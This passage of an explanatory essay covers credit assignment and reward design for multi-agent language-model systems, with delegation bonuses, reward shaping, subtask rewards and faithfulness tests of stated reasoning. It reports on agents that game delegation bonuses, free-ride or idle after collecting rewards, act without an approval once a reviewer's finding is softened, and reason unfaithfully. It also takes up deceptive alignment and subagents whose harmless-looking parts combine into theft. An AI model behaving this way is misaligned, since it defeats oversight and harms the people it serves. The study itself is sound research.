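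Orchestrators sometimes reject even correct answers. One subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because its own date was 2022. Such rejections were rare, at 0.3% or less. More often, orchestrators delegated the same question again after receiving a correct answer (6.4% of the time for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones).

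The obvious remedy is to tell subagents to report what went wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this on the recent growth figures. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 8 points, to 0.51, when it could choose whether to delegate, and by 9 points, to 0.44, when it had to. Both are still far below the single agent's 0.89. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.62 when delegation was optional and from 0.73 to 0.64 when it was required. So reporting a failure is useful only if the orchestrator can respond to it sensibly. Passing up the subagent's entire record would restore the missing information, but the orchestrator would again have to process everything delegation was meant to spare it.

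A finding can also be passed on in a weaker form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied invented office tasks in which a reviewer correctly finds that an action must wait, for example because nobody has approved sending a document to an outside company. Another step then turns the review into a note for the agent that acts. In one case, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the agent tried to send the document. When the note went through several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the reviewer's findings no longer worked as a barrier. When the note left the problem for somebody to deal with later, the figure was 76.7%, and the agent chose a forbidden action 60.8% of the time.

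The remedy here was much more effective. Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and added four items from the original finding: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. The agents then recognised the barrier 99.2% of the time, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Forbidden actions returned in 7.0% of runs when the added text omitted the instruction to stop, but omitting any one of the other three items caused none.

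Instructing the agent to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions almost as much, to 1.6%, but did not repair the notes. Anyone who looked only at the agent's actions would think the finding had been passed on, and a later agent without that instruction would still receive the damaged note. Copying a critical finding unchanged is therefore safer than summarising it and relying on the recipient's caution. The agents in the experiment had instructions not to let mere caveats stop them, which probably made the damaged notes more harmful than they would be for a more cautious agent.

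A fixed form like this works for findings that someone expected, such as a missing approval, but less well for surprises. Suppose a subagent is answering a question about ground-cover plants and comes across the malicious link. It can report the link if it knows that the overseer wants to find out whether the tutor is deceptive. But if it knows only the gardening question, the link will look irrelevant, and the subagent will leave it out even if it faithfully reports everything relevant to its subtask.

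## Rewarding the parts of a task

A subagent that leaves out the malicious link is doing what its instructions ask. Training could teach it to do otherwise, but only if its reward depends on more than the gardening question. Suppose part $i$ of a task learns from the reward

$$R_i = \alpha\, s_i + \beta\, G,$$

where $s_i$ is its own subgoal score and $G$ is the top-level result. If $\beta = 0$, each part learns only from its own score. If $\alpha = 0$, every part learns from the final result. Otherwise the reward is a mixture, and a change in the part's work pays off when $\alpha\,\Delta s_i + \beta\,\Delta G > 0$.

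In the subscription review, cancelling the cheap tool saves 2 but leaves the company 48 worse off if it keeps the main tool. An agent that learns from savings alone cancels the tool, while one that learns from net benefit keeps it. An agent that learns from a mixture keeps the tool unless the weight on savings, $\alpha$, is more than 24 times the weight on net benefit, $\beta$. A mixture can therefore prevent large harms to the goal while allowing small ones. With equal weights, for example, the agent would accept a loss of 1 in net benefit for a saving of 2.

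Any reward with $\beta > 0$ requires somebody to measure $G$, which is the hard part of the tasks that led to factored cognition. The first large experiment with such a task used a reward that did not depend on $G$.

### Summarising books level by level

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at once, so a fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People compared pairs of summaries, and the model learned from these comparisons through reward modelling. Having people read the entire book before giving feedback would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

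Each summary was a separate training episode, and no reward passed from one summary to another. People judged each summary only against its direct input, so they rated a summary of summaries on how well it condensed the text one level below, not on how well it covered that part of the book. Suppose a passage mentions that a minor character owns a key, and the solution to a murder depends on the key 300 pages later. Leaving the key out of the passage's summary barely lowers that summary's rating. The summaries above it cannot restore the key, and their ratings do not fall because it is missing.

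Even so, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues generally found that further training on the passages led to better-rated summaries one level up. This is weak evidence for factored cognition's assumption that improving the parts improves the whole. They did not measure the effect systematically, and the ratings one level up also compared each summary only with its direct input. Those ratings could rise because the input was easier to condense, even if the summary captured no more of the book.

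To test the final summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but their average was much higher. Whole-book summaries also received lower ratings than those for any of the individual tasks, since errors from every level end up in the final summary.

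Training the levels separately creates a further problem, because each level's output is the next level's input. Suppose the model has learned to combine long summaries full of names. After more training on passages, it writes shorter summaries with more pronouns, so the level above receives text unlike anything it trained on. This shift happens after every round of training and is most severe high in the tree and late in the book. An improvement measured at one level while the others stay fixed may therefore not last through the next round.

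Wu, Ouyang and colleagues responded by training on the lowest level first and moving up once its summaries looked good enough. But training on the whole tree brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary directly above them did about as well on whole books, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected that compounding errors and shifting inputs made the upper levels hard to train.

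The finished summaries often read like lists of events. Some were also wrong because a passage lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model called it a marriage proposal, even though it had summaries of earlier passages to refer to. Summaries can also lose information gradually. If a novel shows growing resentment through dozens of small moments, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are a main theme of the book.

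A reward based on the finished summary could, in principle, have trained the model to keep those small moments, or to repeat an ambiguous phrase instead of guessing what it meant. Rewarding each passage on its own did little to encourage either.

### Rewarding every part for the final result

If every part receives $G$ as its reward, no part can gain by harming the goal, but a part of a large team can hardly detect its own effect. To put numbers on this, suppose a team has $n$ parts, each does good work half the time, independently of the others, and $G$ is the number of parts with good work. Good work by one part raises $G$ by 1. Meanwhile, the other parts make $G$ vary with a standard deviation of

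$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{2},$$

which is 1 in a team of five and 5 in a team of 101. To estimate one part's effect with a standard error of 0.5, the small team needs about 8 runs in which that part does good work and 8 in which it does not. The large team needs about 200 of each.

Shared rewards also allow free-riding. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes agents that contribute almost nothing but receive as much credit as the other agents. Unlike a person, a model saves nothing by doing less unless its reward penalizes computation. It can still learn to contribute nothing useful, because training reinforces whatever it did in a successful run.

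For example, suppose two subagents look for the same document and one of them finds it 90% of the time. The other subagent's search can affect the result in only 10% of runs, so its good and bad searches earn nearly the same reward and the subagent learns very slowly. The difference reward would give that subagent no credit for runs that would have succeeded anyway, where someone can compute it.

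In Recursive Agent Optimization, each agent in the tree normally receives a reward for success on its own task. Gandhi and colleagues compared this with a version in which every subagent received the top agent's reward. After 100 training steps on crafting problems of medium difficulty, the model succeeded 89% of the time with separate rewards and 79% with the shared one.

Separate rewards suit crafting problems because a program can check whether a subagent made the item its parent asked for, and most subtasks are smaller versions of the main one. The parent still earns its reward by making its own item, so with separate rewards alone it gains nothing by requesting useless ones. The top agent is scored on the final result, which keeps the goal in the training signal even though no subagent is scored on it directly.

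The balance between levels mattered at least as much as the choice of reward. In a tree with one agent at the top, four below it and 16 below those, the lowest level supplies 16 of the 21 training examples, so training can favour subtasks over the goal because there are more of them. Gandhi and colleagues weighted the examples so that each level counted equally. Without this weighting, success fell from 89% to 75% with separate rewards and from 79% to 61% with the shared reward.

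### Extra rewards for delegating

Moonshot avoided the problem of dividing credit among subagents by not training them. As its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, a correct final answer does not show that every subagent worked well, and a wrong answer does not show that they all failed. Moonshot therefore used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as subagents and trained only the orchestrator. Its reward for producing solution $y$ to task $x$ was

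$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The last term measures the quality of the result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is a bonus for creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is a bonus for the rate at which they finish their subtasks.

The bonus for creating subagents addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. But on its own, the bonus also rewards creating useless subagents, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving the task earns 1 and each subagent earns 0.02. An orchestrator that creates three useful subagents and succeeds 60% of the time earns $0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66$ on average, while one that ignores the task and creates 50 subagents earns 1.

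The bonus for finished subtasks reduces the incentive to create subagents that achieve nothing. But 50 subagents that each add two small numbers would all finish, so a high finish rate does not show that the subtasks were useful.

Moonshot's main safeguard was to reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which leaves only $r_{\text{perf}}$, the reward for the result. An orchestrator that neglects the task then earns nothing for its 50 subagents. However, behavior learned from a bonus can persist after the bonus is removed. If an orchestrator solves the task but also creates a few needless subagents that do no harm, $r_{\text{perf}}$ does not penalize it.

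A limit on running time discourages some of this waste. Moonshot counts "critical steps", adding the orchestrator's own steps in each stage $t$ to those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, because only the longest subagent's steps are added to the orchestrator's. Splitting the 30-step job into three 10-step jobs reduces the count to 13. Adding fifty subagents that take five steps each does not change the count. The limit therefore encourages divisions that save time, but it does not discourage useless subagents that finish quickly.

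On searches that involve collecting many separate items, the trained system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast. It is unclear how much the bonuses contributed. According to the survey of orchestration traces, Moonshot has not disclosed the schedule for reducing them or enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The survey describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for real gains in speed, but Moonshot's report defines it as a reward for creating subagents, which is much easier to earn without doing anything useful.

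Other bonuses have similar weaknesses. The survey reports that agents make redundant tool calls when successful calls earn a reward, and write longer messages when a judge scores their messages. If the judge comes from the same model family as the agents, its scores can also drift with their behaviour and become uninformative. Every mixed reward in the survey used hand-set weights, and the survey found no principled rule for when to reduce them.

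Recursive Agent Optimization has an optional bonus for delegation too. If $s$ is an agent's success on its own task and $\bar{s}_{\text{sub}}$ is the average success of the subagents it created, its reward is

$$R = s + \lambda\,\bar{s}_{\text{sub}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds with the help of four subagents, three of them successful, earns $1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 1.3$. The variant that collapsed in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments used the number of successful subagents instead of the average. In that variant, completing twenty easy subtasks adds 8 to the reward, while completing the main task adds only 1. Averaging caps the bonus at 0.4, and training remained stable.

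But this bonus still rewards an agent for using one useless subagent. An agent that can solve its task alone gets a reward of 1 for doing so, and 1.4 if it also delegates something trivial. Delegating would raise its expected reward even if it lowered its success rate from 100% to 65%, since $0.65 + 0.4 = 1.05$. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only for models that delegate too little at the start, and they set $\lambda$ to zero in their main experiments on crafting and web research.

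### Bonuses that cancel out

According to the survey, an orchestrator will eventually exploit any bonus that encourages delegation early on. This warning is reasonable for fixed bonuses, but a result from 1999 shows how to add rewards that the orchestrator cannot exploit.

The problem was already familiar in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for heading towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward. Their solution starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that can express how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

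$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who rides towards the goal gains exactly what they lose by riding away again, so a circle earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

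Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. They therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

A fixed bonus for each subtask need not cancel. Suppose an agent can do a task by a route with one subtask and a result worth 10, or by a route with three subtasks and a result worth 9. A fixed bonus pays 1 for each subtask. The alternative is a potential equal to the number of subtasks completed so far, which falls to zero when the task ends. With no discounting, the total rewards are:

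| | Result alone | With fixed bonuses | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route with one subtask | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Route with three subtasks | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The fixed bonuses make the worse route look better, even though the agent collects each of them only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that, when language models write the rewards, giving a bonus only once prevents an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of action earns the most reward. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may also gain by delaying the end of the task. Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, only additions of the form $F$ are safe without further knowledge of the task.

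Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the extra rewards have the same effect on certain learners as using $\Phi$ for their initial estimates of how much reward each state will lead to. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, but a potential can also be wrong, and then the learner starts with bad estimates that it has to correct. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to subgoals by asking a language model to score the agent's progress and using the score as the potential. The best policies stay the same even if the scores are badly wrong.

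In the maze with two doors, by contrast, wrong exit values sent the robot through the wrong door because the subtask Exit learned only from its own score. The cancellation works only if the same learner receives the rewards for the whole path. Without discounting, a worker who handles the part from $s_a$ to $s_b$ and receives extra reward only for that part gets $\Phi(s_b) - \Phi(s_a)$ in extra reward. The worker's best choice then depends on whether $\Phi(s_b)$ is right.

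The method also needs a measure of the final result. Once the extra rewards cancel, only $G$ distinguishes one path from another. If nobody can measure $G$, every path from the same start earns the same total, and the rewards give the learner no basis for choosing between them. Potentials can help a model learn a goal faster, but only if the goal can be measured.

Developers often do without the guarantee even when they can measure the result. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the true potentials are unknown in complex environments, so practical methods use other signals of progress. The guarantee doesn't require the true potential, but it is of little use if a poor potential doesn't help the agent learn. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the cancellation for a program that controls language-model agents, but its experiments set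 every potential to zero, so only the final result earns a reward.

### How many subtasks to reward

Fixed bonuses remain attractive because they are simple and often work. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of these bonuses depends on the number of subtasks. They trained a robot-control model on 16 tasks in simulated kitchens, such as putting leftovers in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge. A language model divided each task into subtasks, and the simulator checked when the robot had completed one.

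Each subtask earned a reward only once, and only after the subtasks it depended on. In a lunch-packing task, for example, closing the box earned nothing until the food was inside. The reward for a subtask was

$$\frac{0.6}{1 + T/T_d},$$

where $T$ is the time the robot took and $T_d$ is the average time in human demonstrations. A robot that worked at the same pace as the demonstrations therefore earned 0.3 per subtask. Completing the whole task earned 2.

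| Average number of rewarded subtasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

A few subtask rewards helped considerably, but the robot did worse with 52 than with none. With five subtasks per task, the robot earned rewards for events such as grasping the chicken and putting it in the bowl. In the finest division, it also earned rewards for bringing the gripper within a series of shrinking distances of the chicken.

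The total reward for subtasks grew with their number. At the pace of the demonstrations, five subtasks earn 1.5, 14 earn 4.2 and 52 earn 15.6, while completing the task earns 2. With 14 or 52 subtasks, a robot that completes nearly all of them can therefore earn most of the available reward even if it fails the task. To test whether this mattered, Yin and colleagues kept the 14 subtasks but capped their total reward. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, a little over half of the way back to 50.4%.

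They tested the effect of timing separately. They kept the same five subtasks but moved 78 of the 80 rewards earlier in the same movements. For example, the robot earned the reward for grasping a straw partway through the grasp instead of at the end. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. A robot that has begun to grasp a straw may still drop it, so the early reward is a less accurate measure of the subgoal. The cap addresses a different problem, which is that accurate subgoal scores can still outweigh the goal.

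The figures for these two tests are averages over three evaluations of each trained robot, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Differences of three points could partly reflect that variation. The rise and fall across the eight divisions is more convincing because it also appeared separately in short, medium and long tasks.

Some robots collected their subtask rewards and then stood still until time ran out. Reducing the reward for slow work penalises a robot for delaying its next subtask, but not for standing still after the last reward it is likely to get.

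Most of the benefit came from simply rewarding verified progress. In a separate comparison, where tasks had 2.4 subtasks on average, a fixed reward for each subtask raised success from 41.3% to 47.4%. Adjusting the rewards for speed added 0.5 points, and enforcing the order of the subtasks added another 1.3. The source of the progress signal also mattered. On a second set of tasks, the robot succeeded 96.6% of the time when the simulator verified progress and 94.2% when a model estimated it from video.

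### Dividing up the final reward

Another way to keep subtask rewards from outweighing the goal is to pay them out of the final reward. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, let a language model grade its own work from 1 to 5 on each of $K$ subtasks, such as gathering materials and interpreting results. If the whole run earns $R$ and subtask $k$ receives grade $g_k$, that subtask's share is

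$$r_k = R\,\frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}.$$

If every grade is 1, the subtasks share $R$ equally. In either case the shares add up to $R$, so the model cannot increase the total by grading itself generously.

Suppose two runs of a science experiment both earn 0.4. In the first, the model fails to gather all the materials but correctly interprets what it has. In the second, it gathers everything but misinterprets the results. An ordinary shared reward treats the runs identically. Now suppose gathering and interpreting are graded 1 and 5 in the first run, and 5 and 1 in the second. Their shares of the reward are 0 and 0.4 in the first run, and 0.4 and 0 in the second, so each subtask averages 0.2. Training can then reinforce the gathering in the second run, which is 0.2 above average, and discourage the interpretation, which is 0.2 below. The model also identifies the step that decided each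 subtask's outcome, and the method concentrates the credit around that step.

The method then combines the subtasks with importance weights. If $\bar{r}_k$ is the average share for subtask $k$ over a group of runs and $\bar{R}$ is the average final reward, equal weights give each run a total of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\,(r_k - \bar{r}_k) = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{K}.$$

When the parts have equal weights, the grades cancel out of a run's total credit, so they can only move credit around within the run. With unequal weights, they can also change which run gets more credit. Suppose gathering has a weight of 0.8 and interpreting has a weight of 0.2. Before subtracting the average, a run that earns 0.4, all for gathering, counts as 0.32, while a run that earns 1, all for interpreting, counts as 0.2. Mistaken grades could therefore lead training to favour the worse run, even though the shares add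 up correctly. The grades are also only the model's estimate of what mattered, and checking them would require tracing which steps the result used.

The method raised scores by 11.5 points on simulated science tasks and 9.8 points on a navigation game, compared with standard training on the final reward. It made no clear difference on multi-step factual questions or research reports, where the grades for different subtasks were more correlated. Terzolo and colleagues also let the model reflect on failed runs and try again, which standard training did not include, so the redistribution may not account for all the improvement.

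When the final reward is divided among subtasks and that reward is zero, every subtask's share is zero, whatever its grade, even if the model completed four of the five. If every run in a group fails this way, the shares don't show which run came closest. In the kitchen tasks, a fixed bonus for putting the chicken in the bowl could still distinguish a robot that did so from one that dropped it, but it might also teach the robot to stop there.

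## Testing a learned decomposition

Training on subtask rewards can produce a decomposition that earns those rewards but does little for the top-level goal. Testing for this requires checking both whether the model uses the steps it states and whether those steps serve the goal. A model can follow its stated steps to a useless result, or reach the right answer through reasoning it doesn't state. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's stated reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

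### Whether the model uses its stated steps

Distillation discards the tree, so the steps a trained model writes with its answer may not be the ones that produced the answer. One way to check is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues ran this test in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

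One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first method, the model reasoned freely. In the second, it wrote subquestions (when did each band form?) and answered them in the same context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the answers, much like Ought's isolated workspaces. The researchers then either cut the reasoning short, planted a mistake in one step and let the model redo the later steps, or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

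| | Free reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the steps short (higher means more reliance on them) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The model relied on its steps most when it answered the subquestions separately. The user's suggestion also did the least damage in this setup, because the model answered each subquestion, such as "when did this band form?", without the suggestion in its context. The final step still included the suggestion, which may explain the remaining loss. Accuracy fell by about four points in exchange for the extra faithfulness, and the test covered only one model and four sets of questions.

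If a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases in small open models. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue. They could count wrong answers reliably, but the split between ignored and corrected mistakes depended heavily on how they instructed the model that judged it.

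The planted mistake led Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (normal accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on general knowledge (74.8%) and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems (57.9%). The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the kind of mistake. The same kind of mistake, a changed number or operation, misled the model in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

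These percentages are rough estimates of $q$, the chance that a wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong. With four subquestions per node, $4q$ is about 0.16 at the rate for school mathematics and 1.6 at the rate for the harder reasoning problems, so errors would stay rare in the first case and grow from level to level in the second. The estimates come from chains of reasoning rather than trees, and larger models may be less affected by mistakes. Still, the comparison suggests that a decomposition that keeps errors rare on easy tasks can let them multiply on hard ones.

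Another common test puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, acknowledged such hints about 25% and 39% of the time. With different questions and hints, *Lie to Me* (2026) measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The study's overall rate was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on which of two classifiers scored the reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints much more often than other models.

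*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model may use a hint in its reasoning without always mentioning it. A low rate of acknowledgement would then show that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the model ignores the steps it does state.

Planted mistakes and hints also make the model continue from text it might never encounter in normal use. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided this by sampling 50 continuations from each point in a model's own reasoning. They measured a step's effect as the change in the share of continuations that end in the model's original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the share did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

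In the small model studied most closely, only about 2% of steps had a clear effect. Other models that read the reasoning were poor at finding these steps. The best one without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. So an overseer who reads a list of plausible steps cannot easily tell which ones mattered. But a step without a measurable effect may still be necessary. If the model would work out the same intermediate result in every continuation, writing that result down doesn't change any probabilities, even though the answer depends on it.

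Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center, makes this point about neural networks. The worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues other aims. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from their interactions. The researcher wants a decomposition whose pieces are individually harmless and unable to coordinate.

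Subagents raise the same problem. One subagent could list the company accounts that nobody reviews, and another could prepare a routine payment. Each subagent's work would pass a check on its own, even if the orchestrator used the results to steal money.

### Replacing one part's output

To find out whether a part serves the goal, a tester can improve that part and see what happens to the whole:

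1. Fix a set of tasks and a way to measure the top-level result $G$.
2. Run the system on each task and save what every part received and produced.
3. Have one part produce several new outputs from the same input, and pick one that beats the original by the part's own score.
4. Rerun everything downstream twice, once with the original output and once with the replacement.
5. Compare the values of $G$.

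The replacement has to score higher on the part's own measure because the test is whether a higher subgoal score improves the overall result. Rerunning the original matters because the later parts behave somewhat randomly. If a tester reran only the failed tasks, and only with the replacement, some would succeed by luck and the tester would wrongly credit the replacement.

This procedure measures the total effect of the change, including the changes it causes in later parts' outputs. To isolate the direct effect, the tester can reuse the other parts' saved outputs and rerun only the final combination.

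The outcome can also suggest why $G$ did not improve. If a higher-scoring output lowers $G$, the score measures the wrong thing or the new output is incompatible with the other outputs. If $G$ stays the same, the system may not be using the new output, as when the subscription agent collected correct usage data but left the service accounts out of its comparison. In that case, the tester can replace the recomposition step.

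An expert can also write a correct output for every part. If the system still fails when it uses these outputs, either recomposition is faulty or the decomposition left something out. To tell which, the tester can ask a second expert to produce the final result from those outputs alone. If something essential is missing, the second expert will fail too.

### Testing two changes together

A change that helps today's system may harm tomorrow's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that part A searches for sources and part B writes an answer from them within a time limit. The new version of A returns longer and more complete findings, and the new version of B checks every source it receives. Each helps alone, but together they leave B short of time. The share of tasks that succeed is:

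| | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 60% | 63% |
| New A | 64% | 58% |

If the effects simply added up, the two changes would bring success to $60 + 4 + 3 = 67\%$. The interaction is the distance between that figure and the actual one:

$$58 - 64 - 63 + 60 = -9 \text{ points}.$$

If the two teams each tested their change on the old system, both would report an improvement, but releasing both changes would leave the system 2 points worse than before. If the team for A released first and the team for B then repeated its test on the updated system, the team for B would see success fall from 64% to 58% and could hold back its change.

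Ten parts form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations of old and new versions, so testers have to choose which interactions to check. Parts that pass data to each other are an obvious place to start.

Small effects also require many tasks. Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions on separate sets of tasks and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 62%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each version then needs about

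$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.62 \times 0.38)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}300 \text{ tasks}.$$

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, because tasks with the same result under both versions no longer add noise. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the new version solves and $c$ the share that only the old version solves. The number of tasks, each run with both versions, is then about

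$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[b + c - (b - c)^2\big]}{(b - c)^2}.$$

If the new version gains 6% of tasks and loses 4%, a paired test needs about 2,000 tasks. If the system is so erratic that success with one version doesn't help predict success with the other, pairing stops helping and the number rises back to about 9,300. A replacement test has an advantage here because both runs share the saved work of all the earlier parts.

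Detecting an interaction requires about twice as many tasks per version as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and four versions instead of two. About 920 unpaired tasks per version are enough to detect the 9-point interaction.

### Removing parts and dividing the credit

A simpler test is to remove a part and measure how much worse the result gets, which is the difference reward with "nothing" as the default. This test fails when parts duplicate each other. Suppose two subagents search for the same document, both always find it, and a writer turns it into a correct answer. Removing either searcher changes nothing, so both appear useless, but removing both leaves the writer with nothing to work from. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent has an identical copy, so removing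 any one agent has no effect and no agent receives credit.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every order in which the parts could join the team. A part's value is the average amount by which the result rises when it joins. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the result with only the parts in $S$, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

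In the example, the result is 1 if the team includes the writer and at least one searcher, and 0 otherwise. The members can join the team in six orders. The writer changes the result from 0 to 1 in four of them, and each searcher does so in one.

| | Loss if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 1 | 2/3 |
| First searcher | 0 | 1/6 |
| Second searcher | 0 | 1/6 |

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the team's result, parts that contribute equally receive equal shares, and a part that never adds anything receives nothing.

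*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values as rewards for language-model agents and treats a negative value as a sign that the agent lowers the system's performance. The changes to A and B show that this interpretation can mislead. The new A adds 4 points if it is introduced before the new B and subtracts 5 if introduced after, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The new B adds 3 points if introduced first and subtracts 6 if introduced second, so its value is −1.5. These values correctly add up to the overall fall of 2 points, but adopting the new A and keeping the old B gives the best result, 64%. Shapley values divide the credit for one particular combination and don't show whether another would perform better.

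Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because twenty parts can form more than a million teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls its training method Shapley-based, but because the full calculation is intractable, it credits each agent with how much the result drops when only that agent is removed. Under that formula, the two searchers would again receive nothing. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates the values from a sample of alternative runs, and it replaces actions instead of deleting them so that the rest of the system doesn't have to work with missing input.

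### Tracing and judging contributions

When parts exchange data through a program, a tester can use backward program slicing to find every step that contributed to the result, without rerunning anything. Slicing starts from the result and works back through the code. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a proposer, a model that invents training tasks for another model. The proposer explores an environment, such as a set of simulated phone apps, carries out a task of its own and declares subtasks along the way. It receives a reward of 0.3 for each subtask that does not duplicate another and at most 1 for choosing a task of suitable difficulty, so it could increase its reward by padding a task with pointless subtasks.

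For example, if the proposer retrieves an address from the contacts app and uses it to place an order, a slice that starts from the order keeps the address lookup and leaves out a search through the apps' documentation. Liu, Belli and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's steps fed the final task when the proposer earned subtask rewards. The subtasks became more connected as well as more numerous during training, as the average number of subtask boundaries that data crossed rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per task, while the number of declared subtasks rose from 0.89 to 1.19.

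On AppWorld, the simulated-app benchmark, a model trained on the resulting tasks succeeded 59.67% of the time, compared with 45.83% for the version without subtasks. The two versions differed in both the tasks and the rewards for solving them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

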